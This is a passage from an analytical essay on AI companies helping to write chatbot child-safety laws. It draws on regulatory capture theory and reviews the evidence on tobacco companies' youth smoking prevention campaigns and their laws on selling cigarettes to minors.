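# Industry Co-Authorship of Child Protection Rules for AI: What Tobacco, Alcohol and Gambling Predict

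## What it means for an industry to help write child-protection rules

Companies often help write the rules that protect children from their own products. Tobacco, alcohol and gambling companies did so for decades, and AI companies now do so for chatbots. In September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after consulting OpenAI's ChatGPT. *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) reports that an OpenAI vice president worked with the three legislators who wrote the bill, and that Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon also took part. Anthropic negotiated an exemption from the law's duties by arguing that it does not admit users under 18. Only a year earlier, OpenAI had been trying to stop state AI laws. More such negotiations are likely, since *The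 Chatbot Moment* (Future of Privacy Forum, 2026), a think tank's survey of pending legislation, listed 98 chatbot bills in 34 states early in 2026.

### Forms of involvement

A company can run a prevention campaign, with advertisements, school lessons or leaflets for parents. The campaign produces no rule, though it may persuade legislators that they don't need to write one. The company can also write a voluntary code, which binds only the firms that sign it. It can supply or negotiate the text of a law, and it can fund groups that support the law. Some of these groups are independent, but others are front groups, which appear independent although the interest they represent created or funds them.

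Co-authorship in the strict sense means that a regulated company supplies, negotiates or sponsors the text of a rule that will bind it. This includes codes and laws but not campaigns. The same companies have often used both rules and campaigns, however, so the history of one is hard to understand without the other. The two also overlap. For example, OpenAI and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, worked together on a California ballot initiative to require protections for chatbot users under 18, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation*.

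It is also not unusual for a bill's wording to come from outside the legislature. Pluribus News' *Chatbot risks prompt expansion of Kids Code bills* reports that the coalition behind state "Kids Code" laws, which cover children's safety online, circulates a model bill and extended it to chatbots for 2026. Unlike companies that help write rules for their own industry, the coalition will not have to comply with the rules it proposes.

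### Clauses that decide a law's force

*Common Chatbot Provisions* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) sorts the contents of chatbot bills into six groups, including transparency, age checks, content safety, and liability and enforcement. Much of a law's effect depends on a few drier clauses that can fall under any of these groups.

Preemption is when a higher level of government bars a lower one from passing its own, often stricter, rules. *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the White House was negotiating with Congress to block state AI laws in exchange for federal online safety laws. Companies argue that differing state laws are confusing and cost too much to follow. But under a single standard, no state can try a stricter one.

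A private right of action lets injured people sue, so enforcement does not rest with officials alone. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* describes a batch of similar state chatbot bills that limit the terms on which victims can sue. All of the bills except Georgia's also contain a carve-out, or exemption, for chatbots housed inside another service, which could spare Meta and Google.

The knowledge standard sets how sure a company must be that a user is a child before its duties apply. If the law requires "actual knowledge", a company that never asks about age may have no duties. A California Legislature bill analysis describes one way to close this gap. Under the state's age-signal rules, a developer that receives a signal of a user's age range is treated as having actual knowledge of it, even if it wilfully ignores the signal.

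### Why an industry would want regulation

The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that companies usually seek out regulation rather than resist it. He wrote that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry", which then benefits from it. He reasoned that only the state has the power to compel, and that an industry can use this power in four ways: to get direct subsidies, control the entry of new rivals, hinder substitutes (butter producers would like to suppress margarine), and fix prices.

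Limits on new competitors are often worth more to an industry than cash, because cash attracts newcomers who want a share. Stigler's example was the American quota on oil imports. It cost consumers $5 billion a year in higher prices, and the industry would have found $2.5 billion in cash equally attractive. But refiners would have had to split a cash payment with every new refinery.

Stigler argues that democracies grant industries such favours because following each one takes more effort than it is worth to most voters. A voter who loses a few dollars to a quota has little reason to study it, while the industry that gains has a strong reason to work for a friendlier legislator at the next election. A politician cannot build a majority out of voters who each mildly oppose a different favour.

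Stigler's evidence was mixed. State weight limits on trucks in the early 1930s followed the interests of the railways, and were tighter where railways ran the short hauls on which trucks could beat them. His statistics on occupational licensing were much weaker, and over half the coefficients were not significant. He also found that politics can favour small firms. Under the oil quotas, the smallest refiners received import rights equal to 11.4 percent of their daily input, and the largest only 3.8 percent. A retrospective in ProMarket, an online publication on competition and regulation, lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses. Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that the article never uses the term "regulatory capture", though readers have attached the idea to Stigler ever since.

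Stigler's account leaves out people who support a rule because they think it is right. Bruce Yandle, then executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission, added them in 1983. While reviewing proposed regulations for the federal government for part of the 1970s, he had noticed that industry representatives were sometimes afraid he would succeed in getting rid of costly ones. *Bootleggers and Baptists* explains this using laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sell liquor illegally, support them because they close legal competitors for a day. Officials are also content because the laws are easy to administer.

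Yandle thought the arrangement worked best around a broad public concern, and few concerns are broader than harm to children. In his account, the two parties need not meet, and the moral advocates can be sincere. The rule can still work, since people may well drink less on Sundays even as bootleggers sell more. The two parties disagree over details, such as whether police should patrol the back roads, which Baptists want and bootleggers do not. In a chatbot law, the equivalent dispute would be over the exemptions, the right to sue and the knowledge standard.

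### How a rule can cost rivals more

A rule can benefit a large firm even when the firm has to obey it. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, worked out when. Their market has one dominant firm, which sets the price, and a fringe of small competitors, which accept that price and produce until the cost of one more unit (marginal cost) reaches it. Suppose a compulsory standard now raises everyone's costs. The fringe produces less, buyers turn to the dominant firm, and it can charge more without losing sales. It gains if the price rises by more than its own average cost does. If the standard leaves demand unchanged, that happens when

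ΔMC of the fringe ÷ ΔAC of the dominant firm > 1 + ε ÷ [(1 − σ) × εₛ]

Here ΔMC and ΔAC are the increases in marginal and average cost, and σ is the dominant firm's market share. The elasticity of demand, ε, measures how sharply buyers cut back when prices rise, and εₛ measures how strongly the small firms' output responds to price. With invented values of a 60 percent share, an ε of 0.4 and an εₛ of 1, the right-hand side is 2, so the standard raises the dominant firm's profit if it adds more than twice as much to the small firms' marginal cost as to the dominant firm's average cost. Unlike selling at a loss to drive competitors out, this strategy requires no initial losses, and it works even if every rival survives. Because many chatbots are free to use, a dominant chatbot firm would probably gain more through market share than through higher prices.

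The formula covers costs that grow with output. In *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs*, Hviid and Olczak note that earlier theory concentrated on these costs, and they turn to fixed costs, which are the same whatever a firm's size. Child-safety laws create many fixed costs, such as a yearly risk assessment, an outside audit, a crisis protocol and legal review of all three. The figures below are invented.

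| | Large firm | Small firm |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue | $10 billion | $10 million |
| Users | 400 million | 400,000 |
| Profit before the rule | $1.5 billion | $1.5 million |
| Fixed compliance cost | $2 million | $2 million |
| Cost as a share of revenue | 0.02% | 20% |
| Profit after the rule | $1.498 billion | loss of $0.5 million |

The rule would hardly affect the large firm, but the small one could not survive it for long without raising prices or finding new money. If the fixed cost were replaced by a duty that costs 50 cents per user, such as an age check, the large firm would pay $200 million and the small one $200,000, which is 2 percent of revenue for both. The large firm therefore has reason to prefer audits and paperwork to duties that grow with the number of users, because the paperwork costs it a hundredth as much and reduces future competition. A legislature can exempt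 small firms, but then children who use their products go without protection.

Some rules have had this effect without anyone planning it. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises two examples from the economist Sam Peltzman. Established companies can afford to prove that a new drug is safe and effective more easily than small innovators can. The Dodd-Frank financial reforms of 2010 were meant to make banks safer, but their costs led many smaller banks to exit. Each rule may still have been worth having.

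### Telling capture from influence

It is tempting to run these theories backwards, by finding out who profited from a rule and concluding that they arranged it. Stigler recommended something close to that. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, reject the inference, quoting the economist Roger Noll's point that all regulation redistributes income, so a search for winners is virtually certain to find some. They define capture as regulation, in law or application, that an industry by its own intent and action consistently or repeatedly directs away from the public interest and toward its own. Anyone alleging capture has to do three things:

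- state what the public interest is, in a form that evidence or argument could show to be mistaken;
- show that policy moved away from it and toward the industry's interest;
- show that the industry meant this to happen, and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

Showing that an industry wanted a favorable regulator, or benefited from its decisions, is not enough to prove capture. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railway president against seeking repeal of the act that created the new federal railway commission, since the commission would come to "take the business and railroad view of things". Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture, but Carpenter and Moss observe that it proves only that one man with a stake in the matter predicted it. In 1927 federal regulators declined to widen the band of radio frequencies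 open to broadcasters. The decision suited the existing stations, and historians treated it as a classic case of capture. A re-examination that Moss and Carpenter describe in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention* found no sign that the stations had exerted improper pressure, and listeners and radio manufacturers had wanted the same decision.

Capture also comes in degrees. It is weak if a rule's benefits to the public, minus its costs and the loss due to capture, are still large enough to make the rule worth having. The public then gets less than it should, but more than it would with no rule. Capture is strong if the loss makes the rule no longer worth having, so the public would do better to scrap or entirely replace it. Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is rare. They also think corrosive capture, in which firms weaken regulation instead of using it to keep rivals out, is the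 more common kind today. A single child-safety law could both weaken regulation and keep rivals out if an exemption reduced the largest firms' duties while fixed costs burdened every other firm.

Carpenter and Moss accept that requiring proof of intent will leave some real capture undiagnosed, and evidence of intent is mostly in internal papers that companies keep private. It is also difficult to determine what the public interest is. Carpenter suggests in ProMarket that one could infer it from the statutes Congress has passed. That works when an agency departs from its statute, but not when the industry helped write the statute, so judging co-authored laws requires some measure of the public interest from outside the text.

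### What companies bring to the table

There is a decent case for letting companies help write the rules. Reiss (2014) argues that calling close relations between industry and regulator "capture" condemns them in advance and so hides their benefits. The plainest benefit is knowledge, since a company's engineers know what their filters can detect and how often an age estimate is wrong. OpenAI described its part in the California talks as educating policymakers about how its models work, and pointed out that ChatGPT, unlike social media, has no continuous scroll. A legislator who copied a social media bill would have regulated a feature ChatGPT lacks. The political scientist Nolan McCarty, whose work Moss and Carpenter summarise, goes further, arguing that in complicated fields, officials who depend on a company's information may make decisions that favour it but still serve the public better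 than a ban or no rule.

A bill that industry helped write may also pass sooner. In most American states a bill has to get through committees, two chambers and a governor, and organised opposition can block it at each stage. A weaker law passed this year may protect more children than a stronger one passed five years from now. Companies may also comply better, since a company that helped design a duty knows how to carry it out and has less reason to challenge it in court.

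These are good arguments for listening to companies but weaker ones for letting them draft the rules. An engineer can explain an age check's error rate at a public hearing without proposing the knowledge standard that goes with it. In private negotiations, companies tend to offer technical expertise and proposed wording together, and legislators may find it hard to accept the expertise without the wording.

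### Two yardsticks and a counterfactual

A rule that an industry helped write should be judged separately on whether it protected children and whether it entrenched incumbents, the companies already in the market when the rule was introduced. Entrenchment includes protection from competitors, stricter rules and lawsuits.

A rule may or may not protect children, and it may or may not entrench incumbents, so there are four possible outcomes. It may protect children and leave incumbents no safer than before, which is what everyone involved says they want. It may protect children and also entrench incumbents, as the drug rules Peltzman studied arguably did for patients and large drug companies. Whether that bargain is a good one depends on the size of each effect. It may entrench incumbents and do nothing for children, as Stigler's theory predicts. The fourth outcome, in which a rule does neither,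 is probably rarer than it looks, because even a useless campaign protects the industry if it delays a useful law for a few years.

Answering either question requires a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without the industry's rule. Teenagers may smoke less because cigarettes became more expensive, regardless of any lessons a tobacco company was funding at the time. Choosing which alternative to compare the rule with is harder. Carpenter and Moss compare a captured rule with no rule, which is the right comparison for deciding whether to repeal the rule but not for judging defensive legislation, a milder bill that an industry promotes to displace a stricter one.

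Suppose, hypothetically, that chatbots would seriously harm 100 children a year in a state with no law, 80 under a law the industry backs, and 50 under a stricter bill. The industry's law would prevent harm to 20 children compared with no law, but 30 more would be harmed than under the stricter bill. Whether it helps children overall depends on how likely the stricter bill was to pass without it. If that chance was 40 percent, the expected harm without the industry's law is 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 100, or 80, the same as with it. The industry's law reduces expected harm if the chance was lower than 40 percent and increases it if the chance was higher. Nobody observes this chance directly, but votes on earlier bills and the experience of similar states give some idea of it. Preemption makes the choice matter more because it also blocks the stricter bill in later years.

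How incumbents would have fared without the co-authored rule is just as uncertain. The chatbot market might concentrate anyway, because training a leading model is expensive and almost any worthwhile safety law will impose some fixed costs. A fair test therefore measures how much better incumbents did under the co-authored rule than they would have done under an equally protective one they did not help to write.

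## Tobacco companies' campaigns against youth smoking

American cigarette companies began running campaigns against youth smoking in the 1980s, and Philip Morris alone later said it had spent more than $1 billion on them. The companies used the campaigns to argue that no rule was needed, which is not co-authorship in the strict sense. Lawsuits in the 1990s forced the companies to release internal papers, which provide evidence of intent that is unavailable for most industries.

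### From booklets to television

The Tobacco Institute, the cigarette makers' lobbying group, started with booklets for families, including *Helping Youth Decide*, which it published with the National Association of State Boards of Education. The association withdrew its sponsorship in 1988 after a disagreement over content. The Institute responded by setting up the Family C.O.U.R.S.E. Consortium, a foundation it presented as a non-profit body of educators and youth workers, according to the U.S. Surgeon General's *Preventing Tobacco Use Among Youth and Young Adults* (2012). In the 1990s the industry also provided shops with signs and staff training on the laws about selling cigarettes to minors.

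The television campaigns came later, when Philip Morris was facing a series of lawsuits over its conduct. Its "Think. Don't Smoke" campaign ran from 1998 to 2002 and was aimed at children aged 10 to 14. "Talk. They'll Listen", which ran from 1999 to late 2006, urged parents to discuss smoking with their children. Lorillard, a smaller company, advertised "Tobacco Is Whacko if You're a Teen" in youth magazines and on channels such as MTV between 1999 and 2004, before it too began aiming its advertising at parents. A Philip Morris witness testified that the company spent $657 million on youth smoking prevention from 1998 through 2004.

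Between 1999 and 2003, adolescents saw about as many television advertisements on smoking prevention from Philip Morris and Lorillard as from all state and national tobacco control programmes combined. Adults saw the company advertisements even more often than adolescents did, which is odd for campaigns meant to change teenagers' minds but less so if they were aimed partly at parents.

### Smoking as an adult choice

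The Institute's booklet *Tobacco: Helping Youth Say No* covered peer pressure, responsible decisions and the fact that minors could not legally smoke. A comparable brochure from the American Lung Association also covered disease, the cost of smoking, ways to quit and the example parents set. When researchers described both approaches to seventh-graders at six schools in Memphis, the students rated the Lung Association's more effective on six of seven components. They rated the Institute's higher only on the argument that smoking is illegal.

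"Think. Don't Smoke" took a similar approach. Its advertisements showed confident teenagers giving reasons for not smoking, such as "my mind" and "my body", and left out addiction and long-term disease. In focus groups in 1999, teenagers who were open to smoking complained that the advertisements taught them nothing new and seemed scripted. The phrase "if you're a teen" in Lorillard's slogan implied that smoking might be sensible later on. Critics had warned since 1992 that presenting smoking as an adult activity made cigarettes a forbidden fruit that attracted adolescents.

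The omissions have a simple commercial reason. A company that sells cigarettes to adults can hardly advertise that cigarettes kill their users, because its customers are watching too, but it can tell children to wait. HealthDay's *Big Tobacco's Anti-Smoking Ads Boost Teen Smoking* (2006) reports that Carolyn Levy, who directed Philip Morris's youth programmes, admitted in court that their aim was to delay smoking until 18. Public health campaigns, by contrast, try to stop people from ever starting.

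### How the companies measured success

*Tobacco industry youth smoking prevention programs* (Landman, Ling and Glantz, 2002) reviewed nearly 500 internal documents released through litigation and concluded that the industry started its programmes to forestall legislation restricting its activities. In one paper, the Tobacco Institute hoped that the "adult choice" theme "might prevent or delay further regulation of the tobacco industry". In a 1991 document, Philip Morris listed its measures of success for its youth initiatives, which were a reduction in bills "restricting or banning our sales and marketing activities" and the passage of bills favourable to the industry, and did not include the number of young smokers.

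In the mid-1980s the Tobacco Institute asked its lobbyists to rate the youth programmes as legislative tools, according to *Tobacco industry youth anti-smoking programs designed to promote the industry, study shows* (2002), the University of California, San Francisco's announcement of research by Landman and colleagues. The researchers found detailed company assessments of publicity and legislative results, but no company study of whether the programmes reduced smoking. The companies also collected information on participants' lifestyles, aspirations and attitudes to smoking, much the same information a marketer would need to sell them cigarettes.

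According to a 1991 Tobacco Institute discussion paper quoted by the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, an advocacy group, the institute's youth programme would help to discourage restrictions on cigarette advertising, reinforce the belief that peer pressure rather than advertising causes youth smoking, and push anti-smoking groups "to an extreme". In a 1995 draft speech, the head of Philip Morris warned that the industry would face severe marketing restrictions unless it quickly showed responsibility over young people's access to cigarettes. The company had used similar reasoning in a 1994 memo on a youth campaign for Latin America, which opened with the growing pressure from "anti-tobacco forces" there. The International Tobacco Accountability Bulletin's *Tobacco Industry "Youth Smoking Prevention" Programs* (2002) quotes the memo.

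These company documents may give a one-sided picture. Researchers committed to tobacco control selected them from a large archive, and public relations staff naturally write about public relations. Other employees may have sincerely wanted fewer children to smoke. It is harder to explain why a company that carefully counted legislative bills made so little effort to measure youth smoking.

The papers are much better evidence of what the industry wanted than of what it achieved. Companies cited their programmes when they fought taxes, indoor smoking laws and marketing restrictions, but a legislature that rejected a cigarette tax may have had other reasons.

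### Life Skills Training

One industry-backed programme had good independent evidence behind it. Life Skills Training is a school course about peer pressure, self-esteem and drugs, developed by Gilbert Botvin of Cornell University. Federally funded research had found that it reduced smoking, and in 1997 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, named it one of two programmes that worked.

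*Avoiding "Truth": Tobacco Industry Promotion of Life Skills Training* (Mandel, Bialous and Glantz, 2006) uses company documents to trace how the school course became an industry project. In 1998 a task force of cigarette company executives proposed a budget of about $10 million to take the course nationwide, including $5.8 million to influence decision-makers and about $3.3 million to train teachers. Lorillard and R.J. Reynolds declined to pay. Philip Morris and Brown & Williamson went ahead and hired APCO, a public affairs firm with a long record of tobacco work, to promote the course to schools.

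In a 1999 slide, Philip Morris identified its low credibility as the problem. Its solution was to move youth prevention away from campaigns that exposed the industry's behaviour and toward "positive youth development", in which the industry could be a partner. Life Skills Training suited this plan because only part of one unit dealt with advertising, and that part did not cover the industry's history of marketing to young people.

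This time the companies paid for an evaluation. It followed 1,985 sixth-graders in 24 states and 2,452 in West Virginia who took the course, and a control group of 547. After a year, students who took the course knew more about the physical effects of smoking, but smoking had increased both among them and in the control group. The evaluators considered the groups too different to compare, so they did not test whether smoking had increased more slowly among those who took the course. Smoking rose again in the second year. Philip Morris nevertheless continued the course, and later reported spending more than $37 million on it by 2007 and reaching over a million students.

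The evaluation was too weak to overturn the earlier research, and some of those million students may have benefited. The company's motive doesn't settle whether the course worked, but the company would have had the same reasons to choose the course if it had been useless, as long as schools respected it and it didn't target the industry.

### Three studies of the advertisements

The 1998 settlement between the states and the tobacco companies paid for a rival to "Think. Don't Smoke". The American Legacy Foundation, a new non-profit organisation, launched the "truth" campaign in February 2000. Its advertisements featured rebellious teenagers attacking the industry's marketing. In the best known, "Body Bags", they confronted the industry with the 1,200 people its products killed every day. Researchers could compare the two national campaigns because both were on television at the same time.

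*Getting to the truth* (Farrelly, Healton and colleagues, 2002) used telephone surveys of 12- to 17-year-olds taken before the "truth" campaign started and ten months later. The foundation's longer report on the same surveys (Farrelly, Davis and Yarsevich, 2002) gives samples of 3,439 and 6,233 in that age group and response rates of about 52 percent. In the second survey, 75 percent could describe at least one "truth" advertisement and 66 percent could describe one from Philip Morris's "Think. Don't Smoke" campaign. Teenagers who remembered the Philip Morris campaign were more likely than others to intend to smoke and less likely to want cigarette companies to go out of business. Those who remembered "truth" were less likely to intend to smoke. *Sustaining 'truth'* (Farrelly, Davis and colleagues, 2009) extended the comparison to eight surveys with 35,074 respondents. Those who remembered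 the Philip Morris campaign still had friendlier views of the companies, but the link between remembering it and intending to smoke fell short of statistical significance.

In *Effect of Televised, Tobacco Company-Funded Smoking Prevention Advertising on Youth Smoking-Related Beliefs*, Wakefield and colleagues (2006) used television ratings, rather than teenagers' memories, to estimate how many company advertisements the average teenager had seen in each of 75 media markets over four months. They matched these estimates to school surveys of 103,172 students from 1999 to 2002 and adjusted for cigarette prices, smoke-free laws and other anti-smoking advertising.

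Wakefield and colleagues reported odds ratios, which compare the odds of an outcome in two groups, with 1 meaning no difference. If 25 percent of teenagers in one group smoked, an odds ratio of 1.12 would correspond to about 27 percent in the other. Advertisements aimed at young people had almost no association with smoking, apart from slightly stronger intentions to smoke among eighth-graders (1.04). Among students in grades 10 and 12, each additional viewing of an advertisement aimed at parents was associated with lower perceived harm from smoking (0.93), greater approval of it (1.11), stronger intentions to smoke (1.12) and higher odds of having smoked in the past month (1.12). They suggested that older teenagers were reacting against messages that treated their parents as authorities.

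*The Impact of National Smoking Prevention Campaigns on Tobacco-Related Beliefs* (Davis, Farrelly and colleagues, 2009) follows students in seven communities through three yearly surveys. Of the 34,740 students surveyed in 2000, 16,327 completed all three. The table compares students who often saw each campaign with students who rarely or never did. Every student in the comparison lacked the intention or habit in question at the start.

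| Outcome by the third survey | "Think. Don't Smoke" | "truth" |
|---|---|---|
| Intends to smoke soon | 1.76 | 0.48 |
| Intends to be smoking in five years | no significant link | 0.62 |
| Open to smoking | no significant link | 0.78 |
| Smoked in the past 30 days | no significant link | 0.75 |
| Smoked on 20 or more of the past 30 days | no significant link | 0.73 |

The Philip Morris campaign looks more useless than harmful in these results. Only one measure of intention worsened, and students who remembered the campaign were no more likely to start smoking. Among students at low risk, those who saw it often had about 40 percent higher odds of holding three of the anti-smoking attitudes. It had no such effect on students at high risk, the group a prevention campaign most needs to reach.

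### What the correlations can show

A correlation between remembering an advertisement and wanting to smoke could arise because the advertisement made smoking more appealing, or because teenagers who were already curious about smoking paid more attention to advertisements about it. Farrelly's surveys could not establish which came first because they sampled different teenagers each time. Davis and colleagues could partly establish this because they began with students who had no intention of smoking. But they did not measure how often students saw each campaign until the second and third surveys, and by then some students may have changed their minds about smoking.

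Only recall of the Philip Morris campaign was associated with stronger intentions to smoke. Selective memory could therefore explain the result only if teenagers drawn to smoking remembered the Philip Morris advertisements in particular, not anti-smoking advertisements in general. The foundation's report found that teenagers who were open to smoking liked the Philip Morris advertisements less than committed non-smokers did, which makes that explanation less likely, though people can remember advertisements they dislike.

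Wakefield's ratings data avoid the problem of memory, but they describe a media market and not what any one student saw. In *An Insider's View of Philip Morris' Anti-Smoking Campaign*, Cheryl Olson, a researcher and paid adviser to Philip Morris, objected that the average student had seen an estimated 1.13 parent-directed advertisements in four months, or about 26 millionths of their viewing time. She thought this was far too little to have such effects. She also argued that a sample of over 100,000 called for 99 percent confidence intervals instead of 95 percent.

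Her point about exposure is serious. Taken literally, the results mean that one extra 30-second advertisement raised the odds of recent smoking by 12 percent, which is hard to believe. A high exposure figure for four months might instead reflect years of heavier exposure, or some other unmeasured difference between markets. Her statistical point matters less. A rough calculation from the published intervals suggests that all four findings on parent-directed advertisements remain significant at the 99 percent confidence level, two of them barely, while the eighth-grade finding does not.

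Experiments avoid these problems by deciding at random who sees which advertisements. Researchers in California showed 832 high school students five advertisements from tobacco companies, from "truth", or about drunk driving. Students who saw the company advertisements had more favourable attitudes to tobacco companies afterwards than students in the other two groups. In another Californian experiment, 1,725 ninth-graders watched a television programme with different anti-smoking advertisements inserted. Advertisements with social themes, including all the industry's, did not significantly reduce intentions to smoke, but those showing young people with serious smoking-related diseases did. These results are firm evidence that the advertisements caused the differences, but only in attitudes and intentions measured just after one sitting.

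It is fairly clear that the companies' advertisements did not prevent smoking and made the companies look better. They may also have encouraged some teenagers to smoke, but the evidence for this is much weaker.

### How many smokers "truth" prevented

The most widely cited estimate of what a better campaign, "truth", achieved comes from a 2009 study by Farrelly and others, which followed people aged 12 to 17 in 1997 until 2004. According to *Smoking Initiation Among Young Adults in the United States and Canada, 1998-2010*, the study estimated that "truth" may have kept as many as 450,000 adolescents and young adults from starting to smoke between 2000 and 2004. *Evidence of a dose-response relationship between 'truth' antismoking ads and youth smoking* (Farrelly, Davis and colleagues, 2005) had already found that youth smoking fell more where the campaign was broadcast more heavily.

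The correlations that make "truth" look good are open to the same doubts as those that make Philip Morris look bad. Legacy staff co-wrote several of these studies, and RTI, the research institute that led them, was the foundation's paid evaluator. In the one attempt at a randomised test, researchers raised "truth" advertising to at least the national average in two of the seven communities that Davis and colleagues studied. Awareness rose only modestly there, and smoking did not differ significantly between communities. The difference in awareness was too small for the trial to show whether the campaign worked.

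Youth smoking also fell for other reasons. According to *Cost and Threshold Analysis of the FinishIt Campaign to Prevent Youth Smoking*, the share of 12- to 17-year-olds who smoked fell from 23 percent when the "truth" campaign began to 9 percent in 2013, but by 2009 the campaign's funding had dropped by more than half from its 2001 peak. A later analysis of national data, *Exploring How Exposure to Truth and State-Sponsored Anti-Tobacco Media Campaigns*, found no lasting link between exposure at 18 and starting to smoke over the next two years. It suggests that advertisements designed for younger teenagers may have less effect on 19- and 20-year-olds.

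The evidence for public health campaigns in general is stronger than the evidence for any single estimate of their effect. Farrelly, Duke and colleagues (2017), in *Association Between The Real Cost Media Campaign and Smoking Initiation Among Youths*, followed 5,185 young people and linked a Food and Drug Administration (FDA) campaign to lower odds of starting to smoke. In a recent study, *What types of tobacco control public service advertisements work for Chinese adolescents*, an advertisement from Philip Morris's "Think. Don't Smoke" campaign ranked among the least effective of those shown.

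The 450,000 figure also doesn't measure the harm Philip Morris did by running a weaker campaign, because the company would probably have spent the money elsewhere if it hadn't run it. If the company did greater harm to children, it did so by helping to delay taxes, advertising limits or public campaigns.

### The companies' defence and the 2006 judgment

Philip Morris asked the public to judge it by its actions. Its spokesman David Sutton would not comment on the validity of Wakefield's findings, but said many experts regarded parents as the greatest influence on a child's decision not to smoke. Olson said the company was spending hundreds of millions of dollars on prevention and quitting, well beyond what the 1998 settlement required, and had distributed 70 million brochures for parents. She said it was better for independent researchers to check the materials than for the company to produce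 them alone. She had no part in its television advertisements, and she agreed that tobacco companies' past conduct justified continued scrutiny.

Olson's argument is reasonable for the brochures, which some parents may well have found useful. But it defends the whole effort only if the campaigns worked, and the companies mostly measured how many people they reached. In testimony between 1992 and 2003, their witnesses cited, for example, that 90 percent of 10- to 14-year-olds had seen the advertisements.

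In August 2006 federal judge Gladys Kessler ruled against the major cigarette companies in a racketeering case brought by the US government. She found that they had deceived the public about smoking and marketed cigarettes to young people. In passages reproduced by the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, she also found that their youth smoking prevention programmes were understaffed and received minimal funding compared with marketing. Philip Morris budgeted $110 million for youth prevention in 2003 and spent more than $7.1 billion on sales incentives and promotions that year.

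Kessler also found that the companies had not tried to find out whether the programmes worked across the population. Philip Morris and Lorillard had presented smoking as an adult decision, which made it more desirable to adolescents eager to seem mature. The companies never suggested that parents stop smoking or tell their children how many people smoking kills. She wrote that internal documents suggested the programmes were designed "for public relations rather than efficacy in youth smoking prevention". Her conclusions largely match those of Landman and colleagues, but she reached them after a trial in which the companies could call their own witnesses and challenge the government's.

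Philip Morris took its advertisements aimed at parents off television late in 2006, after Wakefield's study appeared. In 2021 cigarette companies spent $1.8 million on advertising to prevent youth smoking and $8.0 billion on marketing. Critics had been demanding that the companies abandon such campaigns, so the fall in spending on them does not prove bad faith.

### Juul's school programme

In 2018 Juul Labs, then the leading American e-cigarette company, began offering schools its own prevention course while teenagers were taking up its product in large numbers. Researchers writing in the *Journal of Adolescent Health* that year found that the course was not based on evidence, did not adequately explain the harms of products like Juul's, and neglected the role of marketing in young people's use of them. The Tobacco Institute's booklets had essentially the same gaps three decades earlier.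 Juul dropped the course after bad publicity and objections from public health groups.

Juul also gained direct access to children through schools. In September 2019 the FDA sent the company a warning letter citing testimony to Congress that a Juul representative had told students at a school that its product was much safer than cigarettes. The CDC has since advised keeping prevention work in schools independent of the tobacco industry, because the industry's presence may make students more likely to start using its products.

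## Tobacco-backed laws on selling cigarettes to minors

While cigarette companies were advertising to teenagers and parents, they were also helping to write the state laws against selling cigarettes to minors. The companies lost little by supporting these laws, because nearly every state already had one and hardly any state enforced it. According to *Growing up Tobacco Free* (1994), a report by the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body on health, federal investigators found in 1992 that only two states were enforcing their bans. In 13 studies that sent minors to buy tobacco over the counter, an average of 67 percent succeeded. The federal health department estimated that three-quarters of the country's roughly one million tobacco outlets sold to minors, and that these sales totaled over $1 billion a year.

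### Signs and training for shops

In 1990 the Tobacco Institute launched "It's the Law", which supplied shops with stickers, buttons and leaflets explaining that minors could not legally buy tobacco. By February 1992 the Institute was telling state governors that it had distributed more than a million items. The programme had no penalties for shops that displayed the sticker but kept selling to minors.

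Researchers tested this by sending minors into shops. In a 1991 study of 156 Massachusetts retailers, only seven were taking part. Six of those seven (86 percent) were willing to sell to minors, as were 131 of the 149 others (88 percent). Seven shops are too few to support a conclusion, and *Preventing Smoking in Young People* (Richardson, Hemsing and colleagues, 2009) gave the study its lowest quality rating, partly because the study's sampling method was not explained.

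DiFranza, Savageau and Aisquith (1996) ran a better test in *Youth access to tobacco*. Twelve young people made 480 attempts to buy tobacco in Massachusetts, and half the sellers belonged to "It's the Law". Participating shops were slightly less likely to sell illegally (odds ratio 0.87, 95 percent confidence interval 0.57 to 1.35), but the difference could be due to chance. The interval is also wide enough that the study could have missed a moderate benefit.

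The same study also examined a compulsory measure, the remote-control locks that some towns required on cigarette vending machines. In towns without this rule, the odds of an illegal sale were 5.9 times as high from a machine as over the counter. With locks, illegal sales were no more likely from machines than over the counter. The local rule made a large difference, while the researchers detected no effect from the industry's voluntary programme.

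"We Card" followed in 1995. The tobacco companies created the Coalition for Responsible Tobacco Retailing to run it, and added age calendars, training videos and trial purchases by young people. A Californian study found that shops with "We Card" signs sold to minors about as often as shops with no sign, and significantly more often than shops with government signs. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids reports that compliance improved only where shops displayed both kinds of sign. The signs may not explain the difference, since shops with government signs might also have expected inspections.

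Philip Morris made a stronger promise the same year. Under a programme called "Action Against Access", it would withhold slotting fees, the payments a manufacturer makes for shelf space, from shops that sold to minors. This came closer than any other industry measure to using a manufacturer's own money to protect children. Two years later the company had penalised 16 retailers, while hundreds of thousands were selling illegally. According to the U.S. Surgeon General, at least four states sent the company lists of convicted shops, but it did not respond.

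These programmes required clerks to ask for identification and shop owners to train their clerks, and expected children not to ask for cigarettes. The industry also supported laws that penalised minors for buying, possessing or using tobacco. In a later trial in Illinois, described in *Effects of Youth Tobacco Access and Possession Policy Interventions*, police fined minors caught with tobacco about $75. Manufacturers earned money from packs sold to children and faced no penalty for those sales.

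Giving the clerk a duty makes sense because only the clerk can see the customer. But a law could also have given companies further up the supply chain a duty, such as stopping deliveries to shops with repeated convictions. Manufacturers knew which shops they were paying for shelf space.

### How preemption came with the bans

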